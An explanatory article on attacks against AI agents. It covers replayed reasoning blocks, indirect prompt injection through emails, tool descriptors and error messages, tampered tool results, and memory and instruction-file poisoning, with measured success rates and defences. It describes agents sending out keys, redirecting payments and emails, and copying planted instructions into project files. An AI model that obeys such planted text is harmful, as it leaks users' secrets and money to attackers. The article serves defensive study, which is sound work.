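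The researchers also showed that a reasoning block planted in a shared trajectory could steer an agent that later resumed the task, though they demonstrated this on only a few examples and reported no success rate. The planted text was invisible in the conversation, so a user or monitoring program that read only the visible messages would have missed it.

Panfilov and colleagues reported the problems to the providers before publication. Every provider acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks.

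### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues describe the main fix as adding information about the session to the sealed block, so that the block opens only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. Anthropic has published the most detail about its version. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, the service now compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those used to produce the block. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has set the service to remove the affected blocks and continue.

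A separate rule restricts some blocks to the account that created them or to linked accounts. Anthropic presents the context check as a defence against distillation, and says the account rule is also meant to protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts. That is a change from May, when the company saw no security problem in replays.

Anthropic introduced the two rules in stages, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The context check arrived on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1, but only for new accounts. The account rule followed on 28 September with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 became available on 9 November with both rules in force for every account. The table gives the default for each group of models.

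| Claude model | Must the earlier conversation match? | Must the account match? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Only for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Only for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and earlier models | No | No |

All the Claude logs in the July study came from models that predate these rules. Anthropic has other defences, including classifiers that look for distillation, and the published attacks no longer work. But the new account rule does not cover the older blocks, and people may have copied them before the fixes. Panfilov and colleagues advise users to treat any secret in an affected log as exposed, which means replacing passwords and keys.

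OpenAI seems to have had some form of account check before the July study. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user could not resume a session after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key, because the block belonged to a different organisation. LiteLLM, which makes software that routes requests between AI services, describes the same error. These reports are hard to reconcile with Matthew Green's successful replays between accounts. OpenAI may have applied the check only to some accounts or types of block, or introduced it at different times. The published attacks no longer work against OpenAI and Google, which shows that something changed, but not exactly which replays each company now rejects.

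### Keeping reasoning on the server

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers store the reasoning themselves and give the client only a random identifier. A published log would then contain no encrypted text for anyone to recover. The provider would still have to check who was using the identifier, or a stranger could copy it from the log and continue the conversation.

Storing reasoning on the server between requests costs money and makes the service more complicated. It would also be hard to reconcile with what some customers are paying for. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after it has processed a request.

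Short storage times reduce the conflict but limit what an agent can do. In November, Anthropic began testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers so that clients can send smaller requests. A stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Five minutes is enough for a series of quick tool calls, but not for a purchasing assistant that waits until morning for the manager's approval.

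Providers could also delete the reasoning after every turn and return none of it, which is an option with some models. This leaves no hidden text to leak, but the model then has to redo any reasoning it didn't put in its answer.

### Tying a block to its context

Binding lets the provider remain stateless, since the client still carries the block. The context check rejects a block in a conversation where it doesn't belong, but it can't detect someone who copies an entire transcript, because the earlier messages then match exactly. The account rule covers that case. It also prevents a block planted by a stranger from having any effect when the victim resumes the task, because the service drops the block before the model sees it.

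The account rule doesn't separate people who share an account. On Anthropic's own service, the account is the whole organisation, so a colleague who obtains a transcript can still send its blocks. The rule also doesn't separate an application's customers if the application serves them all through one developer account. The developer has to keep their conversations apart and, as Matthew Green warns, prevent users from inserting their own blocks through the chat interface.

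Binding also interferes with legitimate changes to a conversation. Many agents compact their history, and some add reminders or change the list of tools partway through a task, any of which can invalidate the blocks that follow. Anthropic offers replacement features for the common cases, but developers have to adapt their software. If they let the service drop the blocks instead, the model answers without its earlier reasoning and may generate many more tokens.

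Switching accounts or models causes similar problems. The Codex user tried pasting the old conversation into a new session, which lost information. LiteLLM's router sometimes sent follow-up requests through another organisation's key, and all those containing encrypted reasoning failed. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to most other Claude models loses the reasoning from its earlier turns, but that reasoning works again if the conversation moves back.

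Verification can also fail for honest users when a provider makes a mistake. For several hours in January 2026, blocks from one platform offering Claude could cause errors on another. In its incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between platforms until it had fixed the fault.

Even with perfect binding, the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so the secrecy of the text depends partly on the model refusing to repeat it. Some Claude models may now refuse requests meant to extract their reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues call the blocks "semi-hidden" for this reason and warn users never to treat them as confidential storage.

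### Removing blocks before publishing logs

A user who wants to publish a log can delete the reasoning blocks from the published copy. This works however the provider handles keys and accounts, and readers lose little because they can't read the blocks anyway. However, an agent resuming the task from that copy would have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

Partial cleaning is riskier because users can't see which blocks contain a secret. In its developer documentation on preserved thinking, Anthropic advises anyone who removes secrets or personal data from a conversation to remove every later reasoning block too. If the supplier's bank details appear in the third message, any later block may repeat them. The developer should keep the earlier blocks, which the model can still use.

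Deleting the blocks doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. It also depends on each user knowing that the blocks exist and may contain private data, whereas a provider can apply binding to all its customers at once. Panfilov and colleagues raise the possibility of returning readable reasoning, at least from older models, so that users can inspect and redact it themselves. That would make hidden instructions easier to find, but providers would lose their protection against distillation, and users would see harmful details that a model had kept out of its answer.

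## How can a tool result or retrieved document redirect a running task?

Agents have to read text written by outsiders, and that text can change what they do next. A few sentences in an email, a web page or a tool's reply may be enough, and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine or the model. If the agent saves those sentences to memory or a file, the effect can outlast the task.

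### From an email to a tool call

In the supplier example, a manager asks the assistant to answer an email about penalties for late delivery. Suppose the supplier adds a paragraph to the email that makes a comparison with competitors' contract terms look like part of the answer. The mail tool returns the whole message, so the added paragraph enters the context along with the question.

The model can't ignore the email, because its question about penalties is a good reason to search the contracts, and the added paragraph looks like another. If the model acts on the paragraph, it calls the contract tool with a competitor's name. The tool returns the competitor's contract because the assistant has the manager's access to every contract. The model may then include the competitor's prices in its reply.

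Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The purchasing assistant has all three: the contracts, the incoming mail and the outgoing mail. Removing any one would prevent this leak, but the assistant needs them all to do its job.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Agents have since gained many more tools, many of them run by strangers. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 public MCP servers, over half of them hosted by third parties with no standard security audit. Stronger models now resist the crudest attacks. In the *AdapTools* tests, a stock attack that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked in 1.4% of cases against GPT-4.1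 and 39.4% against the much smaller Mistral-8B.

### Changed actions and changed values

Control-flow manipulation changes which tools an agent calls, or in what order. The leak of a competitor's prices is an example, because the agent has to run a contract search that the task didn't require.

Data-flow manipulation changes the values the agent works with but leaves its plan intact. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The assistant finds the invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account, fills in the payment form and submits it. If it takes the account number from a fraudulent email, it still performs the same steps in the same order, but the money goes to the attacker, as in the frauds criminals have long committed against human clerks.

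The two effects need different checks. A reviewer who compares the agent's calls with those the task needs may notice an extra contract search. The wrong account number is inside a call the task does need, so the reviewer has to know the right number to catch it. The fraudulent email may contain only a false statement, which a filter that looks for commands would miss. Designs that set the plan before the agent reads any outside text can block the extra search, but they don't by themselves correct the account number.

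A false value can also change the plan later. If someone alters the delivery date so that a penalty seems to apply, the assistant may start a claim it otherwise would not have.

### Where outside text enters

The routes into the context differ in who can use them, when the text arrives and how easily the user can see it.

| Entry point | Who can write the text | When the agent reads it | What the user can see |
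|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and emails | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message | When the task leads the agent there | The same page or message, though the author can hide text in it |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to or edit the document store | When a search returns the document | The document, if the user opens it |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, or someone who has broken into the service | After each call to the tool | Often only a summary |
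| Tool descriptors | The tool's operator | At the start of the task, even if the agent never uses the tool | Often only the tool's name or a shortened description |
| Descriptors changed after approval | The tool's operator, or whoever takes over the tool | When the agent next loads its list of tools | Often nothing, since the user approved the earlier text |

A tool's operator can tailor each reply to the agent's call, while an outsider who sends an email usually has to guess what the agent is doing. The operator can also use the tool's descriptor to influence how the agent uses other companies' tools.

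### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool descriptor. The company, which makes security software for agents, demonstrated the attack on Cursor's coding agent in April 2025.

In the first experiment, the user connected Cursor to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions that the user would not normally see. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private configuration file and the keys that give access to other computers, and sent both to the tool's operator as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window didn't show the full argument, so the user couldn't see the keys in it.

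The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's descriptor contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent used the trusted tool but entered the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent didn't have to call the malicious tool, and the false address appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

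The first experiment changed the agent's actions, since adding two numbers doesn't require reading private files. The second mainly changed a value, because the user had asked for an email and the agent sent one. An instruction can therefore cause data-flow manipulation just as a false fact can. Both experiments were single demonstrations, and Invariant Labs reported no success rate for either.

Invariant Labs also described the rug pull but did not test it. It recommended that clients show users the full descriptor and store a hash, a short code computed from the text, to detect later changes. A hash of the descriptor can't reveal a change in how the tool works, like the one caused by the malicious line in the postmark-mcp email package's code.

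### Text that answers the agent's own action

Whether a malicious instruction works can depend on where it appears. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that repair one part of a program while another developer controls the service it connects to. The attacker is that developer or someone who has taken over the service. The service may legitimately report its own errors, but its operator has no authority over the agent's files, passwords or commands.

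In the experiments, the agent had to find out why a test was failing. When it contacted the service, the service returned an error message that included malicious advice for fixing the problem. The attacker could not alter the agent's instructions, model, tools or files, and had to wait for the agent to contact the service. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as sending a planted key to the attacker's address.

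The researchers tried ten attacks on five models, in versions of a small to-do application written in four programming languages. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0%.

They then chose three of the attacks and put identical text in three places. The task told the agent to look at the relevant material, so the text reached the model in every trial. Each percentage below is the share of 45 trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

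| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document written before the task | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message returned in response to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent that has just hit an error needs to know how to continue, and a malicious error message offers instructions for doing so. A document written in advance can offer the same instructions, but they are less connected to what the agent has just done. When the attack tried to steal a key, the error message succeeded in 93.3% of trials with both models, while the document never succeeded with either.

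This comparison doesn't show that retrieved documents are safe, because the researchers wrote the text as advice for recovering from an error, which probably suits an error message better than a document. Text written to suit a contract or a policy manual might work better in a document store.

The success of injected text seems to depend on whether it fits the agent's current problem and leaves the agent enough time to act. That would explain the apparent conflict between this result and Wen and colleagues' finding that injected text succeeds less often the later it appears. Wen and colleagues' tasks were short, whereas Fu and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps, and their agent still had a problem to solve when the malicious text arrived.

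### Attackers who can reply again

The operator of a live service can also adapt its responses to the agent's actions. Fu and colleagues built a service that requested each new harmful action only after receiving evidence that the agent had completed the previous one. All three models tested completed all three actions in every one of 15 trials.

In another attack, the service got agents to keep rebuilding and retesting the program up to 100 times. A normal run used about 6,000 tokens on average, while runs in which the agent complied averaged about 12 million, so a victim who pays by the token would face a bill roughly 2,000 times larger. Every action was an ordinary part of debugging, and the attack only made the agent continue for longer.

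Commercial coding agents resisted the attacks better than the simple program the researchers used for most of their tests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% in the simple program to 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products completely blocked two attacks, one that changed file permissions and one that added a login key. When the researchers reworded them in more general terms, these two attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials, so part of the resistance depended on the wording.

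Warning the agent in its standing instructions did not solve the problem. With a general warning about unsafe tool output, the attacks still succeeded in 66.0% of trials against GPT-5.4-mini and 94.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strict policy that listed forbidden operations cut the rates to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the agents then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of legitimate tasks that needed similar operations. A developer may have a good reason to change a file's permissions, and a rule based only on the operation doesn't distinguish the developer's request from an attacker's.

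The tests used a small application, and no person reviewed the agents' actions. Larger projects may have access controls or human approval that would stop some of these attacks. The models are also older than those many developers now use.

### Choosing which results to change

An attacker who alters every tool result is likely to be noticed, so *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies one who can replace up to three results per task. The attacker controls the connection between one agent in a multi-agent team and that agent's tools. The attacker can see the agent's tool calls and the genuine results, but not the messages between agents or anything inside the models.

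The attacker tried to make the whole task fail, for example by causing a wrong answer or a program that doesn't run. Yan and colleagues measured the damage as a drop in the team's benchmark scores, so their figures aren't comparable with the success rates in *CARI*. Most tests used Qwen3-14B for the victims.

| Type of task | Average score without attack | Average score with up to three altered results |
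|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 67.4 | 40.9 |
| Research | 58.7 | 40.1 |
| Using websites | 48.3 | 26.0 |

To find out what made the attack effective, the researchers removed one part of the attacking program at a time. One part judged whether to attack the current tool call or save the attacker's limited changes for later. Without it, the attacker wasted changes on unimportant steps, and the attack lowered the coding score by 17.5 points instead of 26.5 and the research score by 11.5 points instead of 18.6. The same part also judged whether earlier attacks were relevant to the current case, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone.

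Several results the assistant reads in the supplier task have little effect on the outcome. The list of matching contracts is one, since the assistant opens the right contract anyway. The contract clause matters much more, because the draft reply, the scratch file and the memory entry all depend on it. An attacker who could alter only one result would do best to change the number of days in that clause.

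The damage grew as Yan and colleagues raised the number of results an attacker could alter from one to five. The increase was clearest in research tasks, where agents take many steps and can correct a single false result. Teams of agents that check each other's work may therefore catch one false result but miss several that agree.

The attack also worked on stronger victim models. The score of a team using GPT-4o-mini fell from 72.6 to 52.8 on one coding benchmark and from 66.2 to 40.3 on a shopping benchmark. The researchers also tried five detectors based on language models, but these usually missed the altered results. They did not test signed tool results. A signature would expose changes made on the way to the agent, but it wouldn't help if the tool's operator lied.

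### Choosing an action that fits the task

*AdapTools* measures a form of control-flow manipulation in which the attacker tries to make the agent call a particular tool. Wang and colleagues consider two attackers. One runs an MCP server and can see some of the agent's recent activity, such as the last tool it called. The other can only publish text and knows nothing about the task.

In one study, researchers built a dataset of 3,691 ordinary agent trajectories and 277 tools that an attacker could use to steal data, cause financial loss or damage a system. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool. With no added defence, their attack succeeded 26.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier attack. Against Qwen3-8B, the rates were 60.6% and 29.6%.

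The researchers found that when attacks failed, models had often refused because the requested tool was unrelated to the user's task. While an agent is ordering coffee, a request to transfer money looks less strange than a request to delete files. An attacker who can see the agent's last call can guess its likely next call and pick a harmful tool that resembles it. Choosing tools this way raised the attack success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% for Qwen3-8B.

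In these tests, watching the task gave the attacker modest gains of 4.7 and 7.9 points. Even without watching, the attacker could do a lot of harm, and the method did better than the earlier attacks. Fu and colleagues found that where the text appeared had a much larger effect, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different tasks and models.

Reasoning before acting gave some protection. Under one of the older attacks, Qwen3-8B called the attacker's tool in 19.4% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.1% when it didn't. The researchers attribute this to the model comparing each request with what the user originally asked for. This comparison is less likely to expose a false account number in a payment the user did request.

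Two existing detection methods cut the new attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 to 13.3% and 16.1%. With no defence, the attack also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.0% to 44.8%.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

A program can also misdirect an agent by imitating the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a user's browser. Clicking a certain button on the claude.ai website starts a preset task in the extension. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check this record. Another extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore forge the click and start a task.

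The attacker could choose only from nine preset tasks, three of which gave Claude access to the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. According to TechRadar, one example task reads the inbox, identifies promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the "Act without asking" setting was on, the task ran without approval.

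In late April, the security company LayerX showed that another extension could send Claude for Chrome any request, so in May Anthropic restricted outside requests to the nine preset tasks. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed that report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's earlier one. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was still present in the version released on 7 July, and no patch was available on 14 July.

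Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplied no text for the model to read, and the result was the same with each of the three Claude models tested. The attack is closer to a confused deputy, because the extension used the user's authority on behalf of another program. Training a model to distrust outside text would not have helped, because Anthropic had written the request the model received.

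### Use outside the laboratory

People plant instructions for agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few templates. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code, and formatting tricks hid many of the rest.

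Many of these instructions were written without intent to harm anyone, for example to detect automated visitors, protect a site's content, improve someone's reputation or influence hiring software. Google found a similar mixture in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for known patterns, used a model to classify each match by intent and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files.

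Google considered the malicious examples unsophisticated and thought that most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total, so the increase could be a small number of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, and neither study could see private email or company documents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that another security company, Forcepoint, published its own evidence of planted instructions the same week as Google. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

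Finding such text doesn't prove that any agent obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models, and the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the page kept its structure, which helps them recognise comments. These rates are far below those in *CARI*, where the researchers wrote the text for one specific task and delivered it when the agent needed help. A website owner usually knows much less about the agents that will visit.

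The postmark-mcp case is stronger evidence of harm, because the package did copy users' emails to an attacker. But it didn't have to mislead a model. The agent called an email tool its user had chosen, with the right recipient and text, and the tool itself sent the extra copy.

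## What happens when planted text is saved to memory or files?

Suppose the supplier's email falsely states that late-delivery penalties start after thirty days. The assistant puts the figure in its draft, and the manager corrects it before sending the reply. But the assistant has already saved the thirty-day figure to its memory. When another delivery is late that autumn, it finds the note and tells the supplier that no penalty applies. The email is no longer in its context, and the supplier has done nothing since sending it.

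### Saving, retrieving and acting

Memory poisoning does harm only if the agent saves the planted text, loads it again in a later task and then acts on it. The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

If an agent saves 90% of planted notes, retrieves half of those when they matter and acts on half of the ones it retrieves, 22.5% of attempts end in harm. Because these rates multiply, a defender needs to bring only one of them close to zero.

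Whether an agent saves planted text depends on how it writes its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways an agent does this. It may obey outside text that tells it to remember something, or follow a standing instruction to keep useful information. It may summarise a conversation that has ended or grown too long. It may also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. Only the first requires text that looks like a command. In tests on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, the attacks got the intended content into memory 50.46% of the time on average.

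Some agents load their whole memory in every session, while others load only the entries that resemble the user's request. Whether the agent acts on a planted entry once it is loaded depends on the model and on how well the entry fits the task.

### Why a check on the first conversation misses the harm

In the first conversation, the agent does what the user asked. The only sign of the attack is a new memory entry, and agents create those all the time.

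*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested two detectors on emails designed to poison an assistant's memory. A model trained to find prompt injections detected none. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Checking the later conversation has a different problem, because that conversation contains an honest request from the user and an entry from the agent's own memory, but not the email that the entry came from. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo* that agents typically load memories into the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than tool results. A defence that makes the model trust tool results less therefore doesn't cover the same text when it comes back as a memory.

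The user may not notice either. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested whether emails could change a personal agent's memory without the user seeing it, and whether the change affected a later session. These attacks succeeded at least some of the time with every model and agent framework tested.

### Where planted text can wait

| Store | Who can influence what it contains | When the agent loads it again |
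|---|---|---|
| Conversational memory: facts and preferences | The user, and anyone whose emails or pages the agent reads | In every session, or when an entry resembles the user's request |
| Past experience: records of earlier tasks | Anyone whose tasks or content the agent handles, including other users if they share the store | When a new task resembles an old one |
| Project instruction files | The user, colleagues, the agent and installed software | At the start of every session, though the agent may have to choose to open files they refer to |
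| Scratch and working files | The agent, the user and programs under the same account | When a task leads the agent to open them |
| Logs and old transcripts | Anyone whose text the agent read or repeated | When the agent searches its history or opens the log |

An outsider can easily get text into an agent's conversational memory but can't be sure the agent will retrieve it at the right moment. The agent reads an instruction file every time, but outsiders can rarely change it.

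### An attacker who can only ask questions

Early research on memory poisoning mostly assumed an attacker who could edit the agent's memory directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user could poison some agents' memory just by asking them questions, an attack they called MINJA.

MINJA targets agents that keep records of past tasks and use similar ones as examples. The attacker's questions lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning, which it stores as a record. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and copies the reasoning. A medical agent asked about one patient's prescription might look up a different patient's instead.

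The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled hospital records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and the agents later followed the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attacker plants several records about the same victim, so one failed injection doesn't stop the attack.

MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory store. Dong and colleagues argue that shared stores are common, and that an attacker could hijack an account when the store isn't shared. A personal assistant with one user is much less exposed to this attack.

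Outside content can reach the same kind of store. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant false records of successful tasks, which the agent may later imitate as if it had done the work itself.

### Emails that change later tasks

GhostWriter, an attack by Torres and colleagues, works on an assistant with a single user. The attacker can only send emails or calendar invitations. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

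The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. Every agent first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, and the researchers restored the resulting clean memory for each scenario. On average, the agents saved the planted content in about 98% of cases, and in about 60% the attack "activated", meaning it changed the agent's later behaviour.

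Torres and colleagues describe that 60% as the activation rate "after retrieval" but don't say what it is a share of. If it is a share of all attempts, the overall success rate is 60%. If it is a share of only the saved entries, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%.

If it covers only retrieved entries, the retrieval rate matters too. That rate averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell as low as 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. Using 94% for all four models gives an end-to-end rate of about 55%, and using the lowest figures for Gemini and Llama gives about 46%. Both estimates are rough because they multiply averages taken over different agents. However the figure is interpreted, the attack succeeded in roughly half of the tests or more.

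These rates apply when the user makes the kind of request the attacker planned for. In real use, that might happen anywhere from never to every day.

Memory design affected the results. Only two systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, saved less than 100% of the planted content, and both rewrite material before storing it. ExpeL also had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63%. The researchers attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples of past work instead of established facts.

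A standard prompt injection entered memory about as often as GhostWriter's emails, but it activated later in at most 16.7% of cases, largely because the agents rarely retrieved it.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence that scores each entry before saving it and checks it again on retrieval. The strictest version cut the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama, and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

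### A payload that waits for a sensitive topic

Piet and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that the attacker either can write to memory directly or, as in MINJA, is a user of the agent. In Trojan Hippo, the user is honest and the attacker can only send an email. The planted text stays inactive until the user mentions a subject such as tax or health, and then leads the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker.

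The attacker's assumed access is realistic, but many real attackers would know less about the assistant. This attacker knows its system prompt, tools and memory design, and uses a program that refines each email by testing it on a copy of the assistant. Someone attacking a public product could do much of this by building a similar assistant.

The researchers tested the refined emails on new conversations, with four test cases for each of five topics. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker received the data after 100 harmless sessions.

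| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant chooses to save | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a separate model extracts from conversations (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable transcripts of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversations kept in full | 100% | 60% |

The order of the harmless sessions affected the attack's success more than their number did, and success didn't decline steadily as that number rose from zero to 100. The researchers shuffled the sessions 20 times for the assistant that kept recent conversations in full. The attack succeeded in every test case in 14 of those runs and much less often in the other six.

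A stronger model resisted some of these attacks. Emails refined against GPT-5-mini worked on GPT-5 in 70% of cases with searchable transcripts, but in 5% with the list of facts and in none with Mem0. The researchers didn't refine the emails against GPT-5 itself. Doing so would probably have raised these rates.

They also tested four defences. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable transcripts:

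| Defence | Attack success rate | Average score on ordinary tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant can't recall its own earlier answers |
| Save nothing more in a session once the assistant has read email | 5% | 71% | It can't remember what it learned from email |
| Store text in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some memories lose their meaning |
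| Block sending once a session has used email or memories derived from it | 0% | 71% | It can't read an email and then reply |

The last defence guarantees that this attack fails, but the purchasing assistant could not answer the supplier without manual help. Keeping entries short protected transcripts fairly well but had no effect on Gemini's list of facts, where the attack's success rate stayed at 85%. The attacker could write a message short enough to fit.

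### Instructions already in a project file

Coding agents often keep their long-term instructions in ordinary text files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such files already contain malicious text.

In preliminary tests, they also tried to get the agents to write malicious text into their own files after reading outside content. This didn't readily work, but they didn't measure a success rate. The difference from GhostWriter's 98% may arise because the memory systems in that study save most of what they receive, while coding agents seem to protect their instruction files more.

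Malicious text can also get into instruction files when developers copy them from public websites or when installed software edits them. Gadgil and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. Anthropic has since blocked that route.

In the main experiments, the researchers planted one instruction at a time and gave the agent an ordinary task. The instruction to expose a private key was in a file that loads automatically. The other two instructions were in files the agent had to open, one for coding preferences and one for general behaviour. Each percentage below is the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

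| Model | Add code that exposes a private key | Install an outdated package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The columns differ in both goal and file, so they don't show which file is most dangerous. Ten trials also give only rough rates. Still, the stronger models refused the plainly harmful instruction but mostly followed the one that looked like a routine project requirement.

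Refusing an instruction didn't necessarily remove it. In a three-session test, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. Opus told the user that the credit-card rule looked like an injection and asked whether to delete it. Asking respects the user's control over the file, but a less careful model could read the same instruction the next day.

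GPT-5.2 deleted the instruction about the key in every trial of that series. It never installed the outdated package, but in one example it moved the installation instruction into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

A newer study, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026), found much weaker effects for a different goal. The planted text encouraged agents to leave out security checks, framed either as good engineering practice or as a firm demand. The study tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models, on 36 programming tasks. The share of secure solutions changed by -8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

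The newer models may explain part of the difference. The goal probably matters too, since installing a named package is one specific action, while a general preference for fewer checks leaves the agent to decide which checks to skip. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode mentioned it almost entirely in its reasoning, where a developer is less likely to look.

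### Working files and logs that the agent reads again

An agent can also spread planted text through its own work. In Gadgil and colleagues' repeated test, Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. The first session had left the code in a program file, where it would remain even if someone deleted the original instruction. The researchers think Haiku became less suspicious when it saw code that already followed the instruction.

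Scratch files can have the same effect within a longer task. If the purchasing assistant copies the false thirty-day limit into its notes, it may later treat the notes as confirmation of the email, although both come from the same source.

Logs are easier to poison than a selective memory because the logging program usually records everything. Many logs are harmless because no agent reads them. But some agents search old transcripts as a form of memory, as one version of the Trojan Hippo assistant did. Others open a log to find out why something failed, and Fu and colleagues found that agents may follow malicious advice in the log.

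### Comparing delayed and immediate attacks

A model that resists an injection when it first reads it may still act on the same kind of content later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a benchmark for the "Sleeper Attack". The benchmark has 1,896 cases, made up of 474 basic cases in four versions each. In one version, the attack is meant to cause harm within a single request. In the other three, the planted content stays in the conversation history, a memory or a reusable skill and is meant to take effect at the user's next request.

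The researchers tested seven models with simulated tools. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the specified harmful tool calls in the right order with the right details. The table shows the average success rate across the models.

| What the attacker planted | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
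| An instruction that needs more information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

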